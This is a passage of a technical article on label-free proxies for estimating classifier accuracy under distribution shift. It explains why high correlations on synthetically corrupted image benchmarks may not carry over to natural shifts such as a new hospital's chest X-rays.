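# Synthetic image corruptions versus natural shifts in validating label-free accuracy proxies

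## Estimating accuracy without labels, and how the estimates are tested

A hospital takes on a classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The developers trained it on images from other hospitals and measured its accuracy there on labelled images they had held back. The new hospital has different scanners and different patients. It has thousands of X-rays but no labels showing which ones contain signs of pneumonia, and hiring radiologists to label them is expensive. Before relying on the classifier, the staff want to know how often it will be right. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) introduces the problem with almost the same case.

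The labelled images from the earlier hospitals are the source data, and the new hospital's images are the target data. A label-free proxy is a score computed from a model and unlabelled target data, often along with labelled source data. It is used to estimate the model's accuracy on the target data or to rank several models by that accuracy.

Estimating a model's accuracy is a different task from ranking several models. A hospital that already owns a model wants an accuracy estimate, perhaps updated every month. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) built MOVAL for this purpose in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. It corrects the model's confidence separately for each class because class imbalance distorts a single overall correction. A hospital with several candidate models mainly wants to know which is best.

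In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) ranked six public image models for pneumonia detection on PadChest, a chest X-ray collection that was not used to train any of them. Their proxy sorts the target X-rays into bins by predicted probability of pneumonia. They label every image in a bin "negative", train a small classifier on those images plus known positives from the source, and score it on held-out source images. They then repeat this with the label "positive". A large gap between the two scores means the bin holds mostly one class, which is what a good model should produce.

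With a small classification layer trained on source labels, the proxy's ranking of the models had a rank correlation of 0.943 with the true ranking for each of three source datasets (1 would be a perfect match). The obvious alternative, ranking the models by their score on held-out source data, gave 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829. The proxy's advantage appeared when labelled source images were scarce. With 100 held-out images from one of the sources, its correlation averaged 0.911, against 0.749 for the held-out score. The study covers one disease and one target dataset. Larrea and colleagues also removed images from the target set so that pneumonia was as common in it as in the source. This requires target labels, which a hospital lacks, though they say the method does not depend on this step.

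Before a hospital uses a proxy, it should be tested on labelled data whose labels stay hidden until the proxy has made its estimates. The easiest test sets to make are labelled photographs that software has blurred or covered in noise, and much of the published evidence comes from them. Results on these images may not predict how well a proxy works in a hospital. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that most proxies do well on such images but generally fail on natural shifts.

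### The main proxies

A classifier with $k$ classes computes $k$ raw scores, called logits, for each image and converts them into $k$ probabilities that add up to 1. It usually does this with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. The probability of class $j$ on image $i$ is written $p_i(j)$. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, $c_i=\max_j p_i(j)$.

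Average confidence is the mean of these values over the $n$ target images:

$$\mathrm{AC}_T=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

A model's average confidence equals its accuracy if the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it is right on 70% of the images where its confidence is 0.7, and likewise at every other level. Neural networks seldom stay calibrated on unfamiliar data and are usually overconfident. Many studies therefore apply temperature scaling first, which divides all logits by one constant, chosen on labelled source data to bring confidence into line with accuracy. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) tested average confidence on natural variants of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Temperature scaling cut the average error of the accuracy estimates from 18.1 percentage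 points to 6.0.

Difference of confidences (DoC), which Guillory and colleagues proposed, starts from the known source accuracy and subtracts the fall in confidence between source and target:

$$\mathrm{DoC}=\mathrm{Acc}_S-(\mathrm{AC}_S-\mathrm{AC}_T)$$

DoC assumes that the model is overconfident by the same amount on the source and shifted data. Guillory and colleagues also tried a version that applies a regression line, fitted on labelled shifted test sets, to the difference in confidence. Yu and colleagues describe DoC in a third way, as the difference in confidence alone, without the source accuracy. Omitting the source accuracy is harmless when tracking a single model but can change the ranking when comparing several.

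Average thresholded confidence (ATC) comes from Garg and colleagues. One finds a threshold $t$ such that the share of labelled source images with confidence below $t$ equals the source error rate, and then counts the target images that clear it:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[c_s<t]=1-\mathrm{Acc}_S,\qquad \mathrm{ATC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge t]$$

Here $m$ is the number of source images, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A variant replaces the maximum probability with negative entropy, which uses all $k$ probabilities. The number of images below the threshold has to match the number of errors, but they need not be the same images. Nothing guarantees that the two numbers match on the target. Garg and colleagues prove that the source threshold also works on the target in a toy problem with one reliable feature and one misleading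 one, where the shift changes only how often the misleading feature agrees with the label. If the reliable feature also covers a narrower range in the target, ATC overestimates accuracy.

The pneumonia classifier illustrates how much these three can differ. Its accuracy on held-out source images is 80%. Its mean confidence is 0.90 on the source images and 0.82 on the new hospital's images. By construction, 20% of the source images fall below the ATC threshold, and 31% of the new hospital's images do.

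| Proxy | Calculation | Estimated accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.82 | 82% |
| DoC | 80 − (90 − 82) | 72% |
| ATC | 100 − 31 | 69% |

The average confidence estimate is higher than the classifier's source accuracy, even though its confidence has dropped, because the classifier was already ten points overconfident on the source data. DoC subtracts those ten points. If radiologists later labelled the images and found an accuracy of 70%, the three estimates would be off by 12, 2 and 1 points. If overconfidence had instead doubled to 20 points at the new hospital, every figure in the table would be the same, but true accuracy would be 62% and all three estimates would be too high.

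Agreement between models avoids confidence altogether. In its simplest form one trains two models on the same source data with different random seeds, runs both on the target images, and takes the rate at which their predictions differ as the estimated error:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq f'(x_i)]$$

Two models that make the same mistake agree with each other, so shared mistakes lower the estimated error. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes the more elaborate version that Yu and colleagues test. Across many neural networks, target accuracy plotted against source accuracy often falls near a straight line, and the agreement rates of pairs of models then fall near a line with largely the same slope and intercept. Fitting the second line requires no target labels, so a user can use it to estimate a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy.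 The paper does not claim the pattern is universal, but a user can check without labels whether the agreement rates lie on a line.

Neighbourhood invariance measures how steady the predictions are under small changes to the image. Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, made ten altered copies of each test image, with random edits or erased patches, and recorded the share of copies that received the most common prediction. With $r$ copies $x_i^{(1)},\dots,x_i^{(r)}$ of image $i$:

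$$\mathrm{NI}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\frac{1}{r}\sum_{a=1}^{r}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{(a)})=j\big]$$

An X-ray contributes 0.7 to the score if the model labels seven of its ten copies pneumonia and three healthy, or the reverse. The score is not an accuracy, because a model that gives every copy of an image the same wrong label still scores 1. When Ng and colleagues need a numerical estimate of accuracy, they fit a straight line from the score to accuracy.

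The remaining proxies work on the prediction matrix $P$, which has one row of $k$ probabilities for each of the $n$ images. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, noticed that a failing classifier often crowds its predictions into a few classes. They wanted a score that falls when rows become uncertain and also when the predictions bunch together, and chose the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, divided by its largest possible value:

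$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}$$

If a model sorts four X-rays into two classes with full certainty and assigns two to each, its nuclear norm score is 1. If it assigns all four to "healthy", the score falls to 0.71, although average confidence is 1 in both cases. The drop is useful only if the images contain both classes. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the nuclear norm became less reliable once the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as frequent as the most common one. Such imbalance is common in medicine.

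MaNo, from Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, takes a different norm of a similar matrix $Q$:

$$\mathrm{MaNo}=\left(\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}Q_{ij}^{4}\right)^{1/4}$$

The fourth power gives most of the weight to confident predictions. MaNo's distinctive feature is that it builds $Q$ differently depending on how confident the model looks on the test set overall. If the model looks confident, $Q$ holds ordinary softmax probabilities. Otherwise, MaNo replaces the exponential in the softmax with $1+q+q^2/2$, where $q$ is a logit. This function grows more slowly, so it magnifies errors in the logits less than the exponential does. MaNo gives the same score in both of the four-image cases above because the score doesn't depend on which class the model favors.

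Optimal transport brings the class frequencies in explicitly. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, define confidence optimal transport (COT) as the Wasserstein distance between the target probability vectors and the source labels:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\mathrm{COT}}=\min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p_i(\pi(i))\big)$$

Here $\pi$ assigns each target image a label, with the labels required to occur in the same proportions as in the source. The transport cost of each label is one minus the probability that the model gave it. Average confidence is the same calculation without the requirement on proportions. Every image then gets its most probable label under the model, which makes the estimated error as low as possible, so COT's estimate can never be lower. If the model makes four certain "healthy" predictions and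 half the source cases are pneumonia, COT must assign pneumonia to two of the images, at a cost of 1 each, and it estimates an error of 50%. If the new hospital really has no pneumonia cases that week, all four predictions are correct and COT's estimate is badly wrong. Lu and colleagues assume that class frequencies stay close to those of the source. A variant, COTT, applies a threshold to the individual costs, as ATC does to confidence, so that a few extreme costs do not dominate the average.

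Yu and colleagues also test two proxies that work differently. The dispersion score groups images by predicted class and measures how far the group centres lie from the overall centre in the network's feature space. Meta-distribution energy is the average, over the target images, of a quantity computed from the logits before softmax.

### One model on many test sets, or many models on one

Researchers validate a proxy by computing it on labeled target sets without using the labels, then comparing it with true accuracy. They do this in two ways, which Deng and colleagues in 2025 named dataset-centric and model-centric evaluation. In dataset-centric evaluation, they run one fixed model on many test sets and check whether the proxy is high on the sets where the model does well. In model-centric evaluation, they run many models on one test set and check whether the proxy is high for the models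 that do well.

The difference is clearest in DoC. For one fixed model, source accuracy and source confidence are constants, so DoC equals average confidence plus a fixed number and ranks the test sets in the same order. Accordingly, Deng and colleagues (2023) found identical rank correlations for the two proxies with every model they tried. The constants differ between models, so the two proxies can rank models differently. When Deng and colleagues ranked 180 ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2, a second collection made to imitate the original, average confidence reached a rank correlation of 0.709 and DoC reached 0.988.

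A proxy can perform very well in one design and be useless in the other, even with the same kind of image corruption. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the 2023 study, average confidence ranked 95 synthetically corrupted versions of it with a rank correlation of at least 0.98 for each of three networks. The 2025 study instead ranked 65 networks on a single corrupted version with heavy noise. The correlation was 0.049 for average confidence, 0.220 for ATC and 0.939 for the nuclear norm. Average confidence probably did worse here because a single network's overconfidence changes fairly regularly as images get worse, whereas different networks are overconfident to different degrees on the same set.

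Evidence from the first design is therefore relevant to monitoring one deployed model, and evidence from the second to choosing among candidates. Garg and colleagues and Xie and colleagues use the first design, keeping the model fixed and varying the test sets. In ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues use the second, comparing models of mixed architecture on each dataset. They point out that earlier papers often computed correlations within one architecture and got results above 0.95. Such a result does not conflict with a much lower one from ODP-Bench, because the two correlations measure different things.

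### Rank correlation, R-squared and mean absolute error

Rank correlation, in the form of Spearman's rho, compares two orders. With $n$ items (models or test sets) and $d_i$ the difference between item $i$'s place by proxy and its place by true accuracy:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rho is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones, and near 0 for unrelated ones. When few items are ranked, it has few possible values. For Larrea and colleagues' six models, the highest value below 1 is $1-12/210=0.943$, which results from swapping one pair of neighbours. In Xie and colleagues' results on one set of cell images, every single-model value is either 1.000 or 0.500, which is consistent with ranking three test sets. A random order of three items gives a rho of 1 one time in six.

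Rho measures only how well a proxy orders the models, so a proxy that overestimates every accuracy by 20 points still scores 1. Swapping two models at given ranks also lowers rho by the same amount whether their accuracies are nearly equal or far apart. Selection regret, the accuracy lost by deploying the proxy's top model instead of the best one available, does depend on the size of that gap. Some papers report Kendall's tau, which is based on the numbers of correctly and wrongly ordered pairs.

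R-squared is the share of the variation in true accuracy that a straight line through the proxy's scores accounts for, from 0 to 1. It is high when the relation is close to linear, whether accuracy rises or falls with the score. Yu and colleagues report two cases in which a high R-squared accompanied a poor ranking. On one set of test images, meta-distribution energy had an R-squared of 0.881 but a rho of −0.911, so the order was nearly reversed. On another, MaNo had an R-squared of 0.912 but a rho of only 0.475, because a few very inaccurate models extended the line and improved its fit, while the proxy ranked the rest poorly. A proxy that rises with accuracy along a curve can instead have a high rho and a modest R-squared.

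Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between estimated and true accuracy:

$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_i-\mathrm{Acc}_i\big|$$

MAE is the measure that matters to a hospital with one model and a minimum standard to meet. It only makes sense for proxies on the accuracy scale, such as DoC, ATC and COT. The nuclear norm, MaNo and neighbourhood invariance must first be converted to that scale with a fitted function, so their MAE depends on the data used to fit it. A low MAE does not guarantee a good choice of model, since an error of three points can misrank models whose accuracies differ by two points.

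### Kinds of shift

Four terms describe how probabilities can change between source and target. Covariate shift means the inputs change in frequency but the probability of each label given an input stays the same. For example, the new hospital sees more elderly patients, but an X-ray of a given appearance is as likely to be pneumonia as before. Label shift means the classes change in frequency but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, as when pneumonia becomes more common in winter but looks the same on an X-ray. Concept shift means the probability of a label given the same input changes, for instance because the new hospital's radiologists call faint shadows pneumonia and the old hospital's radiologists did not. Subpopulation shift means groups within the classes change in frequency or new groups appear, such as children at a hospital whose model was trained on adults.

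Most estimation methods assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes. Importance weighting, for example, gives more weight to labelled source images whose features are more common in the target, then computes accuracy on the weighted set. If the radiologists' standard has changed, the source labels no longer reflect the standard used in the target, and even accurate weights cannot correct for that. Every method needs some assumption about the shift, since Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work for every kind.

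Papers on proxies often sort their test sets by origin. A synthetic corruption is a change that software applies to existing labelled images, such as noise, blur or compression, usually at severity levels from 1 to 5. A natural shift is a difference in how, where, when or from whom the data were collected. Guillory and colleagues define the two types in similar terms. They class ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, and ImageNet-Rendition, which contains art, cartoons and toys, as natural shifts, though they note that not all of these images are natural photographs. They also note that average confidence made its largest errors on these two datasets.

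Later papers mostly keep the same categories. Xie and colleagues report results on four datasets as natural shift, but in three of them the change is one of style, such as from photographs to paintings or clip art. Only the fourth, a set of cell images, reflects a change in how people gathered the data, between batches of a laboratory experiment. Their subpopulation tests use images that software has already corrupted. An average "under natural shift" may include little that resembles a new scanner or a new group of patients, so it helps to check which datasets went into it.

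## How corrupted-image test sets are made, and why proxies correlate well on them

Research on label-free proxies often uses four sets of corrupted photographs: CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C, TinyImageNet-C and ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced their design in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* to compare how well classifiers cope with noise, blur and bad weather, not to test proxies. The very wide range of difficulty that suits this comparison also makes it easy for a proxy to reach a high correlation with accuracy.

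### From one photograph to 95 test images

Corrupted-image test sets are made from labelled photographs that the classifiers do not train on. ImageNet-C uses the ImageNet validation images, and CIFAR-10-C uses the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) describes CIFAR-100-C as built the same way. TinyImageNet-C applies the same method to small images in 200 classes.

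Software applies one corruption to every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 types of corruption in four families, plus one spare type per family, for a total of 19.

| Family | Main types | Spare type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

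Most of the corruption types imitate something that happens to real cameras. Gaussian noise appears in poor light, for example, and frost appears when ice crystals cover the lens. Where possible, the program also varies the details between images, so each photograph gets a different fog pattern. Researchers can tune their methods on the spare types instead of the main 15, since a model fitted to the test corruptions would look more robust than it is. Proxy papers often use all 19 types as test sets.

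Each type comes in five severity levels, which Hendrycks and Dietterich describe as running from "negligible to pulverizing". They wanted that range because a classifier's score on a corruption adds up its errors over all five levels. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a rise in classification error from 22% on the ordinary ImageNet test images to an average of 64% on ImageNet-C.

Finally, each corrupted image keeps the label of the original photograph. The dataset's release page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), describes image files that begin with the 10,000 test images at severity 1 and end with the same 10,000 at severity 5. All the image files share one label file. With 19 corruption types at five severity levels, the 10,000 photographs become 950,000 images. One photograph of a frog becomes 95 images, all labelled "frog", even where noise hides most of the animal.

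Making a corrupted-image test set takes little work. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, point out that a natural test set requires someone to collect and label new images, while a synthetic one reuses existing labels.

Corrupting the images also holds a great deal constant. All 95 test sets contain the same photographs, so an unusually hard batch of frogs affects every set alike. The labels come from the same annotators, so the labelling rule cannot change. Class frequencies stay the same, and no new groups appear within the classes.

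Some proxies benefit directly from the class frequencies in CIFAR-10-C. COT's assumption about those frequencies is true by construction, and there are none of the rare classes that make the nuclear norm unreliable. High scores on corrupted-image sets like this don't show how either proxy behaves once class frequencies change.

### Why confidence and accuracy fall together

A proxy based on confidence works if the model becomes less confident on the test sets where it makes more mistakes. In the paper that introduced MaNo, Xie and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect this. A network converts an image into a vector of features $z$, and its last layer multiplies $z$ by a weight vector $w_k$ to get the logit for class $k$. The distance from the image's features to the decision boundary of that class is

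$$d_k(z)=\frac{|w_k^\top z|}{\lVert w_k\rVert}$$

The numerator is the size of the logit, so a large logit means the image lies far from the boundary. Xie and colleagues then assume that good boundaries run through regions with few images. If so, most mistakes happen close to a boundary, and they cite earlier measurements on neural networks that found this pattern.

Noise and blur remove the details that separate one class from another, which plausibly pushes images towards the model's decision boundaries. The predicted probabilities become more even, which lowers confidence, and some images cross a boundary and are misclassified. Higher severity levels lower confidence further and cause more errors.

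The link breaks when the network is confidently wrong. Xie and colleagues write each logit as a correct value plus an error $\varepsilon_k$. With $p$ for the true class probabilities and $s$ for the ones the softmax produces, they prove that

$$0\le\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,s)\le\sum_{k}p_k\left(\max_l\varepsilon_l-\varepsilon_k\right)$$

The KL divergence on the left measures how far $s$ is from $p$. If all the logits are off by the same amount, the bound is zero and the probabilities are still correct. The bound is large when the network inflates the logit of a class that is probably wrong. The paper's example is a network trained on the Latin alphabet and then shown the Cyrillic letter "В", which looks the same as a Latin B but is a different letter. The network will assign a high probability to the wrong letter. Adding noise to a Latin B is more likely to lower the network's confidence.

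But a proxy can correlate highly with accuracy without being well calibrated. Suppose accuracy over the five severity levels is 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50%, while average confidence is 95, 89, 83, 77 and 71%. Overconfidence grows from 5 points to 21, but the correlation is exactly 1 because confidence falls 6 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. Many papers use this regularity to fit a regression from proxy scores to accuracy on corrupted sets.

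Some measurements suggest that calibration holds up better on corrupted images than under natural shifts. In *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) report the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping images by confidence) of ResNet18 networks. On CIFAR-10, the error was 0.7 points on clean images and rose from 2.2 to 3.4 points over the five levels of the brightness corruption. On Office-31, a collection of pictures of office objects from three sources, a network trained on pictures from a DSLR camera had an error of 21.7 points on Amazon product pictures and 44.1 points on webcam pictures.

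The contrast is less clear than it looks. Brightness is a mild corruption. The Office-31 network had a calibration error of 21.8 points on DSLR pictures even before any shift, so the figures may reflect how the two networks were trained as much as the kind of shift.

### How severity levels raise a correlation

In dataset-centric evaluation, researchers usually pool all corruption types and severity levels into one correlation. A proxy can then score very well just by separating light damage from heavy damage. In an extreme, invented example, one model is tested on three corruptions at each of five severity levels, and both accuracy and the proxy average 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 at the five levels. Within each level, the proxy ranks the three corruptions in the reverse order of their accuracy.

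| Severity level | Accuracy on corruptions A, B, C (%) | Proxy on A, B, C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87, 90, 93 | 93, 90, 87 |
| 2 | 77, 80, 83 | 83, 80, 77 |
| 3 | 67, 70, 73 | 73, 70, 67 |
| 4 | 57, 60, 63 | 63, 60, 57 |
| 5 | 47, 50, 53 | 53, 50, 47 |

The correlation within any one level is −1. Over all 15 test sets, the differences between levels contribute 200 to the variance of accuracy, 200 to the variance of the proxy and 200 to their covariance. The differences within levels add 6 to each variance and subtract 6 from the covariance. The pooled correlation is therefore

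$$r=\frac{200-6}{200+6}=\frac{194}{206}=0.94$$

Spearman's rho is almost as high, at 0.93. The proxy would still rank a user's images in reverse if they all had damage like that at level 3, although these two figures alone would make it look good.

In this example, the severity number correlates with accuracy more strongly than the proxy does, at −0.985, even though it uses neither the model nor the images. Its correlation would be weaker on the real benchmarks, because corruptions at the same level differ in difficulty. Hendrycks and Dietterich note, for instance, that fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Still, any score that changes steadily with the amount of damage is likely to correlate well with accuracy on these test sets.

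Computing correlations separately at each severity level would remove this effect. Some calibration papers already separate their results this way. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) plots results for each corruption intensity, and *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports them by severity rather than in aggregate.

Pooling also overstates the amount of evidence. Laugros and colleagues sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by how much training on one corruption protects a model against another. They then measured how much accuracy 21 models lost under each corruption. Across the models, the losses correlated at 0.67 on average for two corruptions in the same category and at 0.10 for two in different categories. A model that handles one kind of blur badly will probably handle the others badly too, so 95 test sets made from the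 same photographs and a few overlapping families of corruptions amount to far fewer than 95 independent tests.

### The effect of range alone

A wide range of accuracies raises a correlation even when there are no levels and the proxy's errors are purely random. Suppose the proxy equals true accuracy plus an independent error with standard deviation $e$, and the accuracies have standard deviation $s$. Then

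$$r=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

A proxy with an error of 5 points correlates with accuracy at 0.94 if accuracies spread by 14.1 points, as the five level means above do, but at only 0.51 if they spread by 3 points. The proxy is equally accurate in both cases, with an MAE of about 4 points if its errors are normally distributed. To reach 0.94 over the narrower spread, its error would have to shrink to about 1.1 points.

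A weaker correlation on natural shifts therefore need not mean larger errors. A model's accuracy may vary by only a few points across a hospital's monthly batches of X-rays, and a proxy could then correlate poorly with accuracy even if its estimates are as close to the true values as they are on CIFAR-10-C. A strong correlation on corrupted images also doesn't show that the errors there are small, which has to be checked with MAE.

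Pooling severity levels inflates correlations in the one-model design. The many-model design has no levels to pool, but the spread of accuracies among the models has a similar effect. Among the seven networks Hendrycks and Dietterich compared, the two weakest on clean ImageNet, AlexNet and SqueezeNet, had error rates of 43.5% and 41.8%, while the other five ranged from 23.9% to 31.0%. The standard deviation over all seven is 7.1 points, so a proxy whose independent error has a standard deviation of 5 points should correlate with accuracy at about 0.82. Without the two weakest networks, which few people would now consider using, the standard deviation of accuracy is 2.7 points and the expected correlation is 0.47.

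### GdScore and MaNo on corrupted and natural sets

Two 2024 papers from largely the same group show how these correlations look in practice. One introduced MaNo. The other introduced GdScore, which is based on gradients. GdScore first gives each target image a provisional label: the model's own prediction if its confidence is above 0.5, and a random class otherwise. It then computes the gradient of the usual training loss for the weights of the last layer, which indicates how strongly those weights would have to change to fit the provisional labels. The score is a norm of that gradient:

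$$\mathrm{GdScore}=\Big(\sum_j |g_j|^{0.3}\Big)^{1/0.3}$$

Here $g_j$ is the gradient for weight $j$. A large score suggests low accuracy.

The two papers follow nearly the same protocol. They use three architectures (ResNet18, ResNet50 and WRN-50-2), compute R-squared and rho across the target sets for each one, and average the three results. CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C each provide 95 target sets, one for every combination of 19 corruption types and five severity levels. TinyImageNet-C has 15 corruption types, which gives 75 sets.

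Both papers included natural shifts. For GdScore, Xie and colleagues used Office-31, Office-Home (everyday objects in several visual styles) and Camelyon17 (tissue images from different hospitals). For MaNo, they used Office-Home, PACS and DomainNet, which also vary in style, and RR1-WILDS, the set of cell images. But most of the benchmarks consist of corrupted photographs, eight of the 11 for GdScore and eight of the 12 for MaNo, including the papers' four subpopulation benchmarks, which come from ImageNet-C. On those four, MaNo's average R-squared was between 0.972 and 0.993, about as high as on the ordinary corrupted sets.

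The table shows the published average R-squared values, with a dash where the two papers' main comparisons have no result.

| Test sets | Average confidence | ATC | COT | Nuclear norm | GdScore | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Corrupted* | | | | | | |
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.916 | 0.926 | 0.987 | 0.995 | 0.970 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.988 | 0.977 | 0.991 | 0.996 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 0.727 | 0.693 | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.976 | 0.980 |
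| ImageNet-C | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.993 | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.993 |
| *Natural* | | | | | | |
| Office-31 | 0.493 | 0.593 | – | – | 0.608 | – |
| Office-Home | 0.768 | 0.480 | 0.781 | 0.730 | 0.837 | 0.854 |
| PACS | 0.437 | 0.486 | 0.857 | 0.609 | – | 0.891 |
| DomainNet | 0.671 | 0.507 | 0.894 | 0.805 | – | 0.899 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.944 | 0.942 | – | 0.916 | 0.998 | – |
| RR1-WILDS | 0.937 | 0.779 | 0.953 | 0.877 | – | 0.977 |

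A few of these averages do not match the single-network values behind them. For example, the three values for COT on Office-Home average 0.829, not 0.781. These mismatches do not change the general pattern that R-squared is mostly above 0.9 on the corrupted sets and mostly lower on the natural ones, apart from Camelyon17 and RR1-WILDS.

The Camelyon17 and cell-image results are weaker evidence than they look, because their rho values suggest that each ranks only three test sets. With three points, two unrelated, normally distributed variables give an R-squared of 0.9 or more about one time in five.

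The Office results also rest on few points. Xie and colleagues trained a network on each Office domain and tested it on the others. Office-31 has three domains, which makes six source-target pairs, and most of its published rho values are ones that six points can produce. If each correlation was computed over these six pairs, it combines three networks with the same architecture but different training images, and their overconfidence may differ. The CIFAR-10-C correlation uses a single trained network, so part of the fall in R-squared may come from this difference in design.

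The range of accuracies may explain another part of the fall in R-squared. The scatter of accuracies around a fitted line is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times their overall spread. For average confidence, that is 14% of the spread on ImageNet-C and 48% on Office-Home. If accuracies were 3.5 times as spread out on ImageNet-C as on Office-Home, the scatter in percentage points would be the same on both. R-squared alone therefore cannot show how much of the fall is due to larger errors.

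Comparing proxies on the same test sets avoids this problem, because the accuracies are the same for every proxy. On ImageNet-C, the six proxies in the table have R-squared values between 0.976 and 0.993, which gives little basis for choosing one. On PACS, average confidence has an R-squared of 0.437 and MaNo has 0.891, and the range of accuracies cannot explain that difference. The 0.437 is an average that includes a near-total failure with ResNet50, where R-squared was 0.070.

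Corrupted test sets can even lead researchers to choose the wrong proxy. In the MaNo comparison, Xie and colleagues also tested rotation prediction, which measures how well an extra output of the network recognises the angle by which an image has been rotated. Its R-squared was the second lowest of the 12 methods on CIFAR-10-C (0.840) but the second highest on Office-Home (0.832). The dispersion score showed the opposite pattern, with an R-squared of 0.970 on TinyImageNet-C but 0.069 on DomainNet.

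The same holds for choosing a proxy's settings. In the GdScore experiments, Xie and colleagues varied the confidence threshold for provisional labels from 0 to 0.9. R-squared stayed between 0.959 and 0.972 on CIFAR-10-C but ranged from 0.114 to 0.685 on Office-31. The Office-31 values are noisy because they come from few points, but a researcher who tested only on CIFAR-10-C would have had no reason to suspect that the threshold might matter.

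Both papers report the absolute value of rho, which can hide a reversed ranking. On Office-31, entropy (a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities) has rho values of 0.714, 0.828 and 0.714 for the three architectures, yet the published average is 0.276. That average is possible only if one of the 0.714 values is negative, which means entropy's ranking was reversed for that architecture.

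## What natural shifts change that corruptions leave alone

Corrupted test sets keep the labels, the class frequencies and the mix of objects fixed, but a move to a new hospital can change all three at once. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) distinguishes changes in disease prevalence, the patients, the form the disease takes in the body, the equipment, and how annotators assign labels.

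*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* describes a case where all five were relevant. In the Duke test set, 36 of 78 cases were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset from iCAD. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older.

### Disease frequency

Lipton, Wang and Smola imagine a pneumonia classifier in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). It is trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, and in January it flags 5% of patients. They suspect the true rate is even higher, because a classifier trained when pneumonia was rare will tend to label doubtful X-rays as healthy.

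Confidence is misleading for the same reason. Suppose 10% of source patients have pneumonia, and a classifier detects 60% of the cases and correctly clears 98% of the healthy patients. Its source accuracy is 94.2%. It is right on 76.9% of the X-rays it flags and 95.7% of those it clears. Suppose also that its confidence matches these figures exactly. In winter, 30% of patients have pneumonia, but X-rays within each class look the same as before. Accuracy falls to 86.6%, while average confidence falls only to 92.0%, because more of the X-rays the classifier clears are now missed pneumonias and its confidence in them is still 95.7%. DoC also gives 92.0%. If pneumonia instead fell to 2% of patients, the estimate would be 95.1%, below the true accuracy of 97.2%.

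Real networks are usually less well calibrated than this one. *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2022) found that networks trained on imbalanced classes are overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. A separate correction for each class only partly fixes this. In the later MOVAL paper, Li and colleagues trained a network on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 and tested it only on images from the two rarest classes. Class-specific corrections reduced the MAE from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

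COT has a different problem, because it assumes that class frequencies stay fixed. In the winter example, this assumption makes it count many flagged patients as healthy, and it estimates an accuracy of 87.0%. This is close to the true accuracy only because the errors it counts wrongly roughly offset the real errors that confidence scores don't reflect.

Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate the new frequencies from the classifier's own predictions. In the example it flags 19.4% of the winter patients. If it still flags 60% of pneumonia cases and 2% of healthy patients, the share with pneumonia, $q$, must satisfy

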